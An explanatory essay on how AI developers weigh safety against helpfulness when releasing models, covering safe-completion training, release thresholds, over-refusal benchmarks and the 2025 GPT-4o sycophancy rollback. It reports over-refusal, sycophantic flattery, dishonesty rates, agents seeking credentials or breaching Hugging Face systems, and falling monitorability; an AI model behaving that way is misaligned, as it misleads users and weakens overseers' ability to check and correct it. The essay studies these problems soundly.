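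The Artificial Analysis index is limited as evidence about a trade between safety and helpfulness, for two reasons. First, the firm tests closed models through their developers' own services, which may include safety filters, but runs downloadable models without any. A closed model could therefore score higher because of its filters rather than its training. Second, the index concentrates on harmful requests that have no legitimate use. This makes it a weaker guide to ambiguous requests, where it is hardest to help honest users while refusing dangerous ones.

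### Safe-completion training

OpenAI introduced safe-completion, a training method meant to improve both safety and helpfulness, with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI's short introduction to the method, explains that the company's earlier models had learned to sort requests into those to answer fully and those to refuse. Safe-completion training evaluates the model's answer instead of the request.

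Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrate the problem with a question about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, trained in the older way, gave full technical details when the question was worded neutrally, but refused to give the same information when the wording was slightly more suspicious. Someone planning harm could therefore get the details by wording the question neutrally.

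Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples:

1. OpenAI assigns each safety-related prompt to a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, that has a written policy.
2. A reasoning model receives the prompt with the policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. It can answer fully, give general guidance without dangerous detail, or decline and suggest alternatives.
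3. Another model checks the answers against the policy, and OpenAI discards the unsafe ones.
4. The model in training sees the original prompt without the policy and learns to produce the same reasoning and answer. It has to learn the policy, because it will not have the text in front of it.

In the second stage, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. One grader scores safety (*s*) from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another scores helpfulness (*h*), also from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering a safe alternative or a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product:

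*r* = *h* × *s*

The invented scores below show how this works for the pyrotechnics question.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General guidance and the relevant safety standards | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| More detailed guidance with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Multiplying the scores gives both extremes a low reward, so the model learns to say something useful that is also safe. But the last row has the highest product, so enough extra helpfulness can outweigh a minor violation. OpenAI could prevent this by giving minor violations much lower safety scores.

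Anthropic used a stricter rule to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each pair of answers, it preferred the one with the lesser policy violation, and chose the more helpful one only if both complied. This rule would favour the general guidance over the more detailed answer. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more violations than its predecessor. A training rule rewards good behaviour on the training prompts, and the model may behave differently on others.

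OpenAI also loosened its policy on illicit behaviour when it adopted the new method. Models previously had to refuse a request if it too closely resembled one for advice on wrongdoing. The test is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a practical guide. Part of the gain in helpfulness between o3 and GPT-5 may therefore come from the new policy rather than the new training method.

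### What OpenAI's experiments found

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. The versions were meant to be otherwise identical, so comparing them tests the method better than comparing o3 with GPT-5. They gave both versions about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and an AI grader judged four answers to each.

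The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. On a four-point helpfulness scale, its safe answers scored slightly higher for harmless and dual-use prompts and more than a point higher for malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts came largely from replacing bare refusals with warnings and safe alternatives. This is an improvement, but it doesn't reduce over-refusal, because the model was right not to provide what those users had asked for. The small gain on harmless prompts is the better measure of whether over-refusal fell.

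Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy then compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Their judgements are a useful check on whether the new policy had simply made the results look better.

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe-completion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 |

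Yuan and colleagues describe the two versions as matching on safety. Treating the prompts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 1 to 5 points in favour of safe-completion, so an overall loss of safety is unlikely. The share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. Helpfulness rose without an overall loss of safety, which is strong evidence that the refusal-trained version could have been more helpful without being less safe.

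The AI grader found a small safety regression on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues argue in a footnote that the additional failures were probably less severe, since the safe-completion version's unsafe answers were generally milder. This may be right, but the category covers crimes and weapons, so the regression should have been discussed in the main text.

They also tested the models on 620 prompts related to dangerous biology. The safe-completion version matched the other on safety and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. In the comparison between released models, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, versus 42.7% of o3's. Those models differed in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the training method.

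The pyrotechnics question also shows that safe-completion can give some honest users less help than before, even though it improves average results by giving more people partial help. GPT-5 withheld the electrical specifications and offered safety standards, a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers. A licensed technician would find that less useful than o3's complete answer.

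In September 2026, OpenAI reported another improvement on both measures, describing GPT-6 Astra as a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol in responding safely to harmful requests and avoiding needless refusals of harmless ones. Its safety overview includes no figures for the claim. A Pareto improvement makes at least one measure better and none worse, so the claim depends on which measures are included. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, so it was not a Pareto improvement in safety as a whole.

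### The Pareto frontier

Models can be plotted by how often they over-refuse and how often they give harmful answers. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. The developer of a model that is not on the frontier could use existing methods to improve one measure without worsening the other. Once a model is on the frontier, improving one measure means either accepting a loss on the other or finding a better method.

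Al Hasan and Biswas' OR-Bench results include several generations of the same model families, so they show both kinds of change.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.85% | 4.30% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.91% | 0.33% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
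| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |

Between Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2, harmful answers fell by 4 points and over-refusal rose by 2. Qwen-2.5 then brought over-refusal back down without any measurable loss of safety, which suggests that the extra refusals weren't necessary for Qwen-2's safety gains. Llama-3.1 refused about a third as many harmless prompts as Llama-3, and the small rise in harmful answers was well within the margin of error.

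By these figures, only Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-32B are on the frontier. Every other model in the audit did worse than one of them on at least one measure and no better on the other. Qwen-2.5-32B is larger than most of the others and costs more to run, so a developer of small, cheap models may be unable to match it. The fairest comparison is therefore with models of similar size and speed. The frontier also depends on the test, and a model that did well on OR-Bench could do badly on long conversations or in another language.

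Better methods can improve the trade-off between safety and helpfulness only up to a point, because a model that has only the text to go on must treat a nurse and a poisoner alike if they send the same words. Safe-completion reduces the problem by allowing answers between full help and refusal, but it gives the model no way to tell the two people apart.

A trade-off between safety and helpfulness that is unavoidable for a model on its own may be avoidable for a product that has more information about its users. A hospital could verify its staff, for instance, or a developer could use an account's history, as OpenAI does when it makes Astra stricter with flagged users. Such checks have drawbacks, including less privacy and the risk of wrongly flagging honest people.

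### When a developer can call a regression unavoidable

Although nobody can prove that no better method exists, a developer can show that it looked for one and that the loss in safety came from refusing less.

Evidence that a model traded safety for helpfulness should start with the over-refusal and violation rates of the old and new models, measured on the same prompts and broken down by subject. Google reported better instruction following for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but instruction following does not measure over-refusal. The drop in over-refusal and the rise in violations should also appear in related subjects. A trade-off is a plausible explanation if the new model refuses fewer medical questions and gives dangerous medical advice more often. If it instead refuses fewer political questions and helps with fraud more often, the rise in violations probably has another cause.

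The developer should then compare several versions of the new model, trained to be more or less strict. If every version that refuses less also breaks policy more often, that is good evidence of a trade-off in the developer's current method. If one version does better on both measures, the regression was avoidable. Similar models from the same company also provide useful evidence, as GPT-5.2 Thinking does for GPT-5.2 Instant.

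Anthropic's work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows why it is worth trying to fix a drop in safety before accepting it. An early version was more willing than previous models to answer ambiguous questions about children. Anthropic judged that this did not appear to increase the risk of real harm significantly, but the answers still fell short of its internal standard. Its specialists shared the results with the training team, which produced new versions to address the problem. The released model did about as well on child safety as earlier models and still made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals in standard mode. Had Anthropic released the early version, it could have wrongly presented the drop in safety as necessary for a more helpful model.

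The developer should also test the complete product, because a safeguard outside the model may prevent the additional violations. OpenAI relied on such safeguards to contain sexualized text from GPT-5.2 Instant. But a filter that blocks many harmless requests moves the over-refusal from the model to the filter, so the developer needs to measure the violation and over-refusal rates again with the safeguard on.

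Often the developer could have avoided the regression but chose not to spend the time or money. Another round of training might have delayed the release by a month, or a slower model might have been safer. Those can be good reasons to go ahead, but a developer that gives them should say how much time, money or speed it would have had to give up, instead of calling the regression unavoidable.

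## Deciding how much worse is acceptable

A developer may be unable to avoid a safety regression with its current methods and still be wrong to accept it. Suppose reliable tests show that a new model breaks policy on 9% of prompts, up from 5% for the old one, and refuses far fewer harmless requests. The developer could use any of four rules to decide whether to release it:

- Release the model only if it is no less safe than its predecessor.
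- Release it if its violation rate is below a fixed ceiling, such as 10%.
- Release it if the additional violations are mild.
- Release it if the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm.

This model fails the no-worse rule but passes a 10% ceiling. The other two rules can't be applied using violation rates alone. Because the rules can lead to different decisions, a developer that waits for the results before choosing a rule can usually find one that its model passes.

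### No worse than the predecessor

Under the no-worse rule, the developer only has to compare the new model with the old one. Nobody has to agree on how much harmful content is tolerable in general, because the old model is already in use and people have some experience of the harm it does. In practice, the developer allows a small margin for measurement error, as in a non-inferiority test.

Railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good". French law applies a version called GAME ("overall at least equivalent") to trams, metros and some railways. Every new system and every modification, however small, must leave passengers, staff and third parties at least as safe overall as before. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the state agency that oversees these systems, explains what the comparison may include.

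The guide limits what "overall" can mean. A city cannot defend a less safe tram by arguing that its passengers would otherwise travel by road, because STRMTG expects that argument to lower the safety of future systems. It also cannot offset a higher risk of derailments, collisions or fires with a lower risk to individual pedestrians. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse a drop in safety by saying that its users would otherwise choose a more dangerous chatbot, or argue that a model that gives more help with weapons makes up for it by producing fewer insults.

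French law also requires the comparison to account for advances in good practice, so matching an outdated tram is not enough. A project that relies on comparison with an existing system must choose one with a good operating record that the state's inspectors accept. It must also show that it has identified every difference between the two systems.

That last condition is difficult to apply to AI. Engineers can list the parts of a tram that have changed, but nobody can list every way a newly trained model will behave differently from the old one. Developers have to rely on samples of behaviour, which may miss a regression.

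#### The EU's version

The EU has a similar idea for the most advanced AI models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It allows a developer to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for one particular risk, if three conditions hold:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen.
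2. The model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

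The reference model has to meet conditions too. It must either have been on the market before the code came out, or have been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, with the report received by the EU's AI Office. The developer must know the model well, which the code assumes for the developer's own models, and must have no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable. The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information.

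A model that qualifies can skip some checks, including testing by independent evaluators. The comparison therefore affects how much scrutiny a model gets, but is not itself a test for release. It is also of little use to a developer trading safety for helpfulness, because a model that is much more capable than the reference fails the second condition even if it refuses the same requests.

The code bases the release decision on what it calls risk acceptance criteria. For each serious risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the new model has not reached. It must explain why staying within a given tier makes the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests understate its abilities or someone gets around the safeguards. If any risk is unacceptable, the developer may not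 go ahead. It must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and assess it again.

These criteria always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale hacking; and large-scale manipulation. Developers must look for other risks of comparable scale, but a rise in explicit stories or insults would rarely qualify. The code requires a limit, but each developer chooses its own tiers and therefore where the limit falls.

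#### Objections to the rule

A rule that a new model's safety scores must be no worse than its predecessor's preserves the old model's mistakes. If the old model had a low violation rate because it refused everyone, including nurses and novelists with legitimate requests, any successor that helps them may fail to meet the rule. Taken literally, the rule would prevent a developer from replacing a model that refused everything.

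The rule also demands little when the predecessor scored badly. Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases in one honesty test, and a successor with the same rate would pass. STRMTG tries to prevent this in transport by requiring a good operating record and current good practice, but AI has fewer agreed standards for a model to meet.

### How small losses add up

A developer that lets each model score slightly worse on safety than the previous one can lose a lot of safety over several releases without breaking its own rule. If it allows a score up to 2 points worse each time, and five releases in a row are each 1.8 points worse, the fifth will be 9 points worse than the model the developer started with.

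| Release | Violation rate | Rise since previous model | Rise since original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | – | – |
| First | 6.8% | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Second | 8.6% | 1.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Third | 10.4% | 1.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Fourth | 12.2% | 1.8 points | 7.2 points |
| Fifth | 14.0% | 1.8 points | 9.0 points |

All five models pass, even though violations nearly triple. This is called baseline drift. The remedy is to compare every release with the original model as well as the previous release. With the same 2-point tolerance, the second release then fails because it is 3.6 points worse than the original.

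A strict non-inferiority test against the previous model would also stop these releases, since a developer would need more than 100,000 prompts per model to show that the true rise was below 2 points when the measured rise was 1.8. But ten successive releases that each raised the violation rate by half a point could each pass with a few thousand prompts, and together they would double the rate from 5% to 10%.

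A fixed reference works only if the developer keeps the old model available and reruns it whenever the test changes. Otherwise, the changes in score cannot be reliably added up, as with Google's Flash models.

A fixed reference can become too lenient when models improve. If a later release cuts violations to 3%, a comparison with the original 5% would still allow the next one to reach 7%. The developer could use the safest model so far as the reference instead, but that model may have been safest because it refused too much. A better policy is to change the reference only by deliberate decision, after checking both the violation and over-refusal rates of the new one.

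The EU code offers some protection against drift. A model can serve as a reference only if it has undergone a full assessment or was already on the market when the code came out. A model that skipped parts of the assessment because it was "similarly safe" therefore does not seem to qualify, which should prevent a long chain of models from each relying on the last.

### A fixed ceiling

A ceiling on violations stays the same however bad the previous model was. It also lets a developer correct over-refusal, as long as violations stay below the ceiling. Its main weakness is that it permits any amount of worsening below that level, so the choice of ceiling matters a great deal.

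In August 2025, xAI (2025) published two numerical limits in its risk management framework. A model had to answer less than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 50% on MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure. Grok 4.1 Thinking met the second limit with a rate of 49%, up from Grok 4's 43%.

Passing at 49% is weak evidence that the model was really below the ceiling. MASK has 1,000 questions, and treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 52%. The version of Grok 4.1 that answers without reasoning scored 46%, with an interval of about 43% to 49%, so it passed more convincingly. A developer can avoid this problem by requiring the whole interval to fall below the ceiling.

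The reason for the 50% limit is also unclear. A ceiling should reflect how much harm is tolerable, but xAI did not explain why lying in just under half of these situations was acceptable. The limit was 7 percentage points above the rate of the model then in use, so a new model could be clearly worse and still pass. The framework described sycophancy as another tendency that might make models harder to control but set no ceiling for it, so Grok 4.1's sycophancy rate could nearly triple without affecting whether the model passed.

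xAI no longer publishes the ceiling. The framework that xAI (2026) brought into effect on 30 June 2026 contains no reference to MASK and no numerical limit. In language close to the EU code's, xAI promises to use risk tiers and safety margins, and says its final decision will reflect an overall judgement of the evidence. Judgement can catch problems that a single test misses. But anyone could compare Grok 4.1 with the old ceiling, and nobody outside xAI can do the same for a model released under the new framework.

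Google uses fixed limits for child safety. Google DeepMind said Gemini 3 Flash met the required launch thresholds, which expert teams had developed, but it published no figures for the thresholds or the results. For its content policies in general, it reported only that the model did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash or better. It makes sense to use a fixed limit for the most serious content and a comparison for the rest, because the harm from sexual material involving children does not become tolerable when an earlier model also produced it.

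#### OpenAI's unstated limit

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit, without new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization". This wording would allow OpenAI to go past the limit if it found another way to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. That may be reasonable, since monitoring is valuable mainly as a check on behaviour, but OpenAI did not say how strong the other evidence would have to be.

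Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out that OpenAI did not explain how it might define the limit either. When GPT-6.2 Astra proved harder to monitor in some tests that November, outsiders could not tell how close it had come to the limit. An unstated limit may still restrain a company internally if staff know the figure and cannot easily change it, but to everyone else it is only a statement of intent.

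Some OpenAI staff want limits that apply to every company. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, argued for shared bounds on monitorability to avoid "races to the bottom", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), calls for widely mandated safety bars that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. A developer with a strict limit may lose customers to a looser rival, and a shared limit removes that pressure. Neither man proposed a figure.

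### Accepting mild violations

Google defended Gemini 2.5 Flash by saying that most of the flagged answers were mild or had been graded wrongly, and Google DeepMind defended Gemini 3 Flash the same way. This reasoning is sound up to a point, because a developer that looked only at the violation rate could reject a harmless change and approve a dangerous one.

The developer decides what counts as mild, often after seeing the answers. The reviewers may know that a launch depends on their verdict, and without a written standard they can gradually become more lenient. A written definition would help because people who disagree about individual cases could still argue about the same standard. In its tests of Astra as a coding agent, OpenAI graded misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud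 data without approval.

Evaluators who grade misbehaviour by severity still need to look at each kind of behaviour separately. OpenAI found less serious misbehaviour (levels 1 and 2) in 13.6% of the tasks for Astra, down from 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Within those levels, however, Astra looked for credentials such as passwords more often than Sol did. A bank might care more about that increase than about the overall fall.

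Reviewers can also miss rare severe answers. If they read 300 violations and find no severe ones, the true share could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a popular product that produced a million violations would produce 10,000 severe ones.

Mild violations can also do serious harm in large numbers. One insulting joke about an ethnic group does little harm, but a tool that writes thousands an hour is useful to someone running a harassment campaign. A developer that uses this rule should write down its severity levels before testing, allow no increase in the most severe violations, and cap the increase in mild ones.

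### Weighing harm against benefit

Only the fourth rule takes into account the benefits lost when a model refuses. Under this rule, a developer estimates how much good the new model would do and how much extra harm, and releases it if the good is greater. The developer can therefore accept a worthwhile regression and reject even a small one that brings no benefit.

British workplace safety law has long involved this kind of weighing, because it requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *ALARP "at a glance"*, a short guide from the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes this as weighing a risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. HSE can decide most cases by looking at established good practice. It uses more formal methods, such as cost-benefit analysis, for complex, novel or especially hazardous situations.

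HSE deliberately favours safety when weighing cost against risk. Its guidance on cost-benefit analysis says a company must adopt a protection unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose a machine guard costs £1,000 a year and prevents injuries valued at £800. The guard would fail an ordinary comparison of cost and benefit, but the company must fit it because £1,000 is not grossly more than £800.

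#### Removing a protection that already exists

Engineers use the term "reverse ALARP" for an argument that an existing protection can be removed because the saving outweighs the added risk. For example, a company that already has the £1,000 guard might propose to remove it because the saving is greater than the £800 of extra injuries. If HSE's test applied only to new protections, a company could fit the guard one year, as the law requires, and remove it the next.

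HSE's test of gross disproportion would therefore rarely allow reverse ALARP. Removing a guard would be justified only if keeping it cost far more than the harm it prevented. The published wording concerns proposed protections, so applying it to existing ones is an inference. But the case for keeping a guard is usually stronger than the case for fitting it, because the company has already paid to install it and shown that work can continue with it in place. HSE is reviewing its 2001 ALARP guidelines for inspectors, so the details may change.

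Releasing a model that refuses less is a form of reverse ALARP. The old model's refusals are an existing protection, and the developer proposes to remove some of them because they are a nuisance to users. HSE's standard would require the developer to show that this nuisance was grossly disproportionate to the harm those refusals prevented.

#### When the benefit is helpfulness

The comparison with a factory holds only in part, because some of the benefit of a helpful model is that it makes people safer. A parent who learns how much paracetamol is dangerous may take a child to hospital in time. HSE's guidance separates health and safety benefits from other benefits, which it treats as savings that offset the company's costs. A developer following that distinction could weigh poisonings prevented equally against poisonings caused. Faster essays and higher subscription revenue would count as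 savings, and would have to outweigh the harm by a wide margin.

The gains also go to different people. In the factory, the company keeps the saving and the workers bear the risk, which is a good reason to weight the test against the company. When a model refuses less, many of the gains go to users. An adult who asks for frank information about the dangers of a drug receives the benefit and bears most of the risk, so a heavy weighting seems paternalistic. If the model becomes more willing to write fraudulent emails, strangers bear the risk and the heavy weighting is appropriate. In both cases the developer also profits from a more popular model, so it is not a neutral judge.

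There is also no accepted measure of the harm done by a needless refusal. A developer can still work out how bad a harmful answer would have to be to change the decision. In the earlier worked example, the looser model helped about 27 more people for each extra harmful answer. If benefits and harms count equally, releasing it is worthwhile if the average harmful answer does less than about 27 times as much damage as a needless refusal. If the benefits must be three times the harms, the limit falls to about 9 times.

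Those limits hold only if few requests are harmful. If half are, they fall to 1.4 and 0.5, and almost any real harm would then be enough to reject the model.

Rare disasters can dominate the calculation. Suppose that one harmful answer in every 1,000 contributes to something 100,000 times as bad as a needless refusal. That one answer alone brings the average damage from a harmful answer to 100 times that of a needless refusal, far above the limit of 27. Nobody can measure such a small probability well, so the result would depend almost entirely on a guess. For weapons and other catastrophic risks, a ceiling is safer than a calculation, because a company could change the calculation's result by changing one uncertain number.

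### Counting safeguards outside the model

Whichever rule it uses, a developer can argue that system-level safeguards make up for a worse model. Users interact with the finished product, so it is reasonable to judge that. French transport law allows something similar. STRMTG accepts that special maintenance or operating rules can make up for a structural weakness in a tram system if the operator justifies them.

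An existing safeguard does not offset the new model's higher violation rate. Suppose a filter catches 80% of violations from either model. If the old model's violation rate is 5% and the new model's is 9%, the product's rate rises from 1% to 1.8%, the same 80% increase as without the filter. To get back to 1%, the developer would need a filter that catches about 89% of violations.

The filter may also be worse at catching the new violations than the old ones. If it still catches 80% of the old kind but only half of the additional 4 points, the product's violation rate rises to 3%. This could easily happen when a model starts giving subtle, partly helpful answers to requests it used to refuse, which are harder to recognize than obvious abuse. The developer therefore has to test the filter on the new model's own violations.

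Under the EU code, the more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the European Commission expects the developer to test it, including against people trying to defeat it. The developer must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got around it, and how likely it is to become less effective.

Safeguards also work only where they are turned on. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said that the safeguards in its released products at the time would probably have prevented the break-in. Customers who build on a model directly may lack the developer's filters. A developer that relies on a safeguard should require it everywhere the model is available, or judge the versions without it separately.

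OpenAI puts limits on the argument. It runs its content tests without system-level safeguards to make sure the model's underlying behaviour meets its standard. It also said that Astra's monitoring could not replace good alignment as models become more capable, and warned that the extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. A developer that loosens a model to help more people may lose most of that benefit if it then adds strict filters.

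### The rules applied to three releases

The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 fare under the four rules, with safeguards in the last row.

| Rule | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than predecessor | Fails on text and images, unless grading errors explain the rises | Instant fails on hate and jailbreaks; Thinking passes on content but fails on invented answers | Fails on dishonesty and sycophancy |
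| Fixed ceiling | Unknown: no published figure for the tests that worsened | Unknown: no published figure for the tests that worsened | Passes on dishonesty, with Thinking at 49% against a 50% limit; no limit for sycophancy |
| Mild violations | Passes if Google's review is right | Unknown for hate and jailbreaks; OpenAI called some of Thinking's behaviour in coding tasks "arguably benign" | Unknown: no published severity review |
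| Harm against benefit | Unknown without over-refusal rates | Unclear for Instant; Thinking probably passes | Unclear for dishonesty; probably fails on sycophancy |
| Safeguards | Not part of Google's defence | ChatGPT safeguards for sexualized text only | None stated for either problem |

The no-worse rule gives the clearest results because it depends only on the score changes that the companies published. The 6-point rise in dishonesty for Grok 4.1 Thinking is larger than chance would normally produce on 1,000 questions, but the 3-point rise for the other version is not, so the rule's result for that version is less certain.

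Whether a release's benefits outweigh its harms is a judgement. GPT-5.2 Thinking did better in ten of eleven content categories and deceived real users less often, which probably outweighs its tendency to invent answers about missing images. GPT-5.2 Instant is harder to judge, because its violation rate nearly doubled for hate but fell almost to zero for mental health. If many of the users represented by the hard test are in crisis, the release may have prevented more harm than it caused. Grok 4.1's main benefit was that users preferred its conversation, but a developer should not count that preference as a benefit where it came from sycophancy.

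Different kinds of content need different rules. A developer could set a maximum violation rate for each of the gravest harms. For everything else, it could compare the new model with a fixed reference model and weigh harm against benefit only when a regression exceeds a set tolerance. Under that policy, OpenAI would have had to check GPT-5.2 Instant's violation rate for sexual content involving minors against the maximum, and no improvement elsewhere could have offset a failure. The rise in hateful answers would have exceeded any ordinary tolerance, so OpenAI could have released the model only after showing what users gained and why it could not give them that gain with fewer hateful answers.

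## Who makes the decision

A limit on safety regressions works only if someone is responsible for applying it and has the authority to stop a launch. For catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, AI developers have mostly given that job to committees and senior executives, but it is often hard to find out who decides about everyday harms, such as a rise in hateful or sexual content.

### Approval at four developers

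Google DeepMind leaves the decision to its Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal governance body. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the council reviewed early ethics and safety assessments, gave the developers feedback and later decided whether to release the model. It also reviewed assurance evaluations of ordinary content, which covered Google's content policies, including child safety.

The council may still not have weighed the regression. Google DeepMind does not say whether the council saw the development tests or only the more favourable assurance results. If it saw only the assurance results, it could not have asked why the two sets of results conflicted. The model card also omits who sits on the council, who could overrule it and what reasons it gave.

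OpenAI has a more detailed process, but only for severe risks. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides. A board committee on safety and security can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, adds oversight by the directors of the company's Irish subsidiary for EU purposes.

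These arrangements may soon change, because OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). For now, OpenAI records why it considers a severe risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. It publishes details of its assessments in system cards, but not the internal debate.

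Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also deals with catastrophic risks. In the 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Before going ahead, they had to share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors. The trust could not veto the decision. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

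Specialist teams at Anthropic handle ordinary content. Their tests led the company to retrain an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet because of its answers about children. The specialists could evidently get a model changed, but it is less clear whether they could have stopped a launch.

xAI's process is the hardest to follow. Its August 2025 framework provided for a "risk owner" for each area, such as weapons or loss of control, but did not describe a committee that approves releases. The June 2026 version relies on an overall judgement of the evidence, so it matters a good deal whose judgement that is.

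| Developer | Who decides | Everyday content? | Who can overrule | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council | Yes | Not stated in the model card | A short defence in the model card |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | No, severe risks only | The board | Assessments in system cards |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No, catastrophic risks only | The board, under its ordinary powers | Main findings in system cards and reports |
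| xAI (2025 framework) | Unclear | No, mainly severe misuse and loss of control | Unclear | Test results in model cards |

### Harms too small for the formal process

OpenAI's definition of severe harm illustrates how much these processes leave out. Its Frontier Governance Framework deals with hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The harms it covers include a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. When GPT-5.2 Instant's violation rate for hate nearly doubled, the additional violating answers could have hurt many people and still fallen far below that level.

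OpenAI uses "manipulation", the category closest to everyday content, to mean organized efforts such as election interference. It calls its approach to that risk exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing beforehand. Sexual content, insults and unhealthy attachment to a chatbot do not fit any of the four categories.

OpenAI checks such content before a launch. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes safety tests that could block a release, most of them about direct harm by malicious users, but does not give the score needed to pass or name anyone who could waive it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card still covers ordinary content and the Preparedness assessment in separate chapters.

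The split saves time. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and having executives and directors fully review each one would have been slow. A lighter process makes sense for small changes as long as someone can recognize when a change is not small, which OpenAI failed to do in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company expected the change to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

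The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. Afterwards, OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Staff who specialize in model behaviour also talked to it, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, although it had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

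The company therefore had to decide whether to rely on favourable numbers or act on unease that nobody had measured. It went ahead with the release because the trial users had responded well, and later said that this was "the wrong call".

The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise mental health concerns. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

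The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it partly measured how much users liked being agreed with. A person who asks whether to quit a job in a rage may give a thumbs-up to a model that agrees. The testers were better placed to notice the problem because their job was to compare the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles, which explicitly discourage sycophancy.

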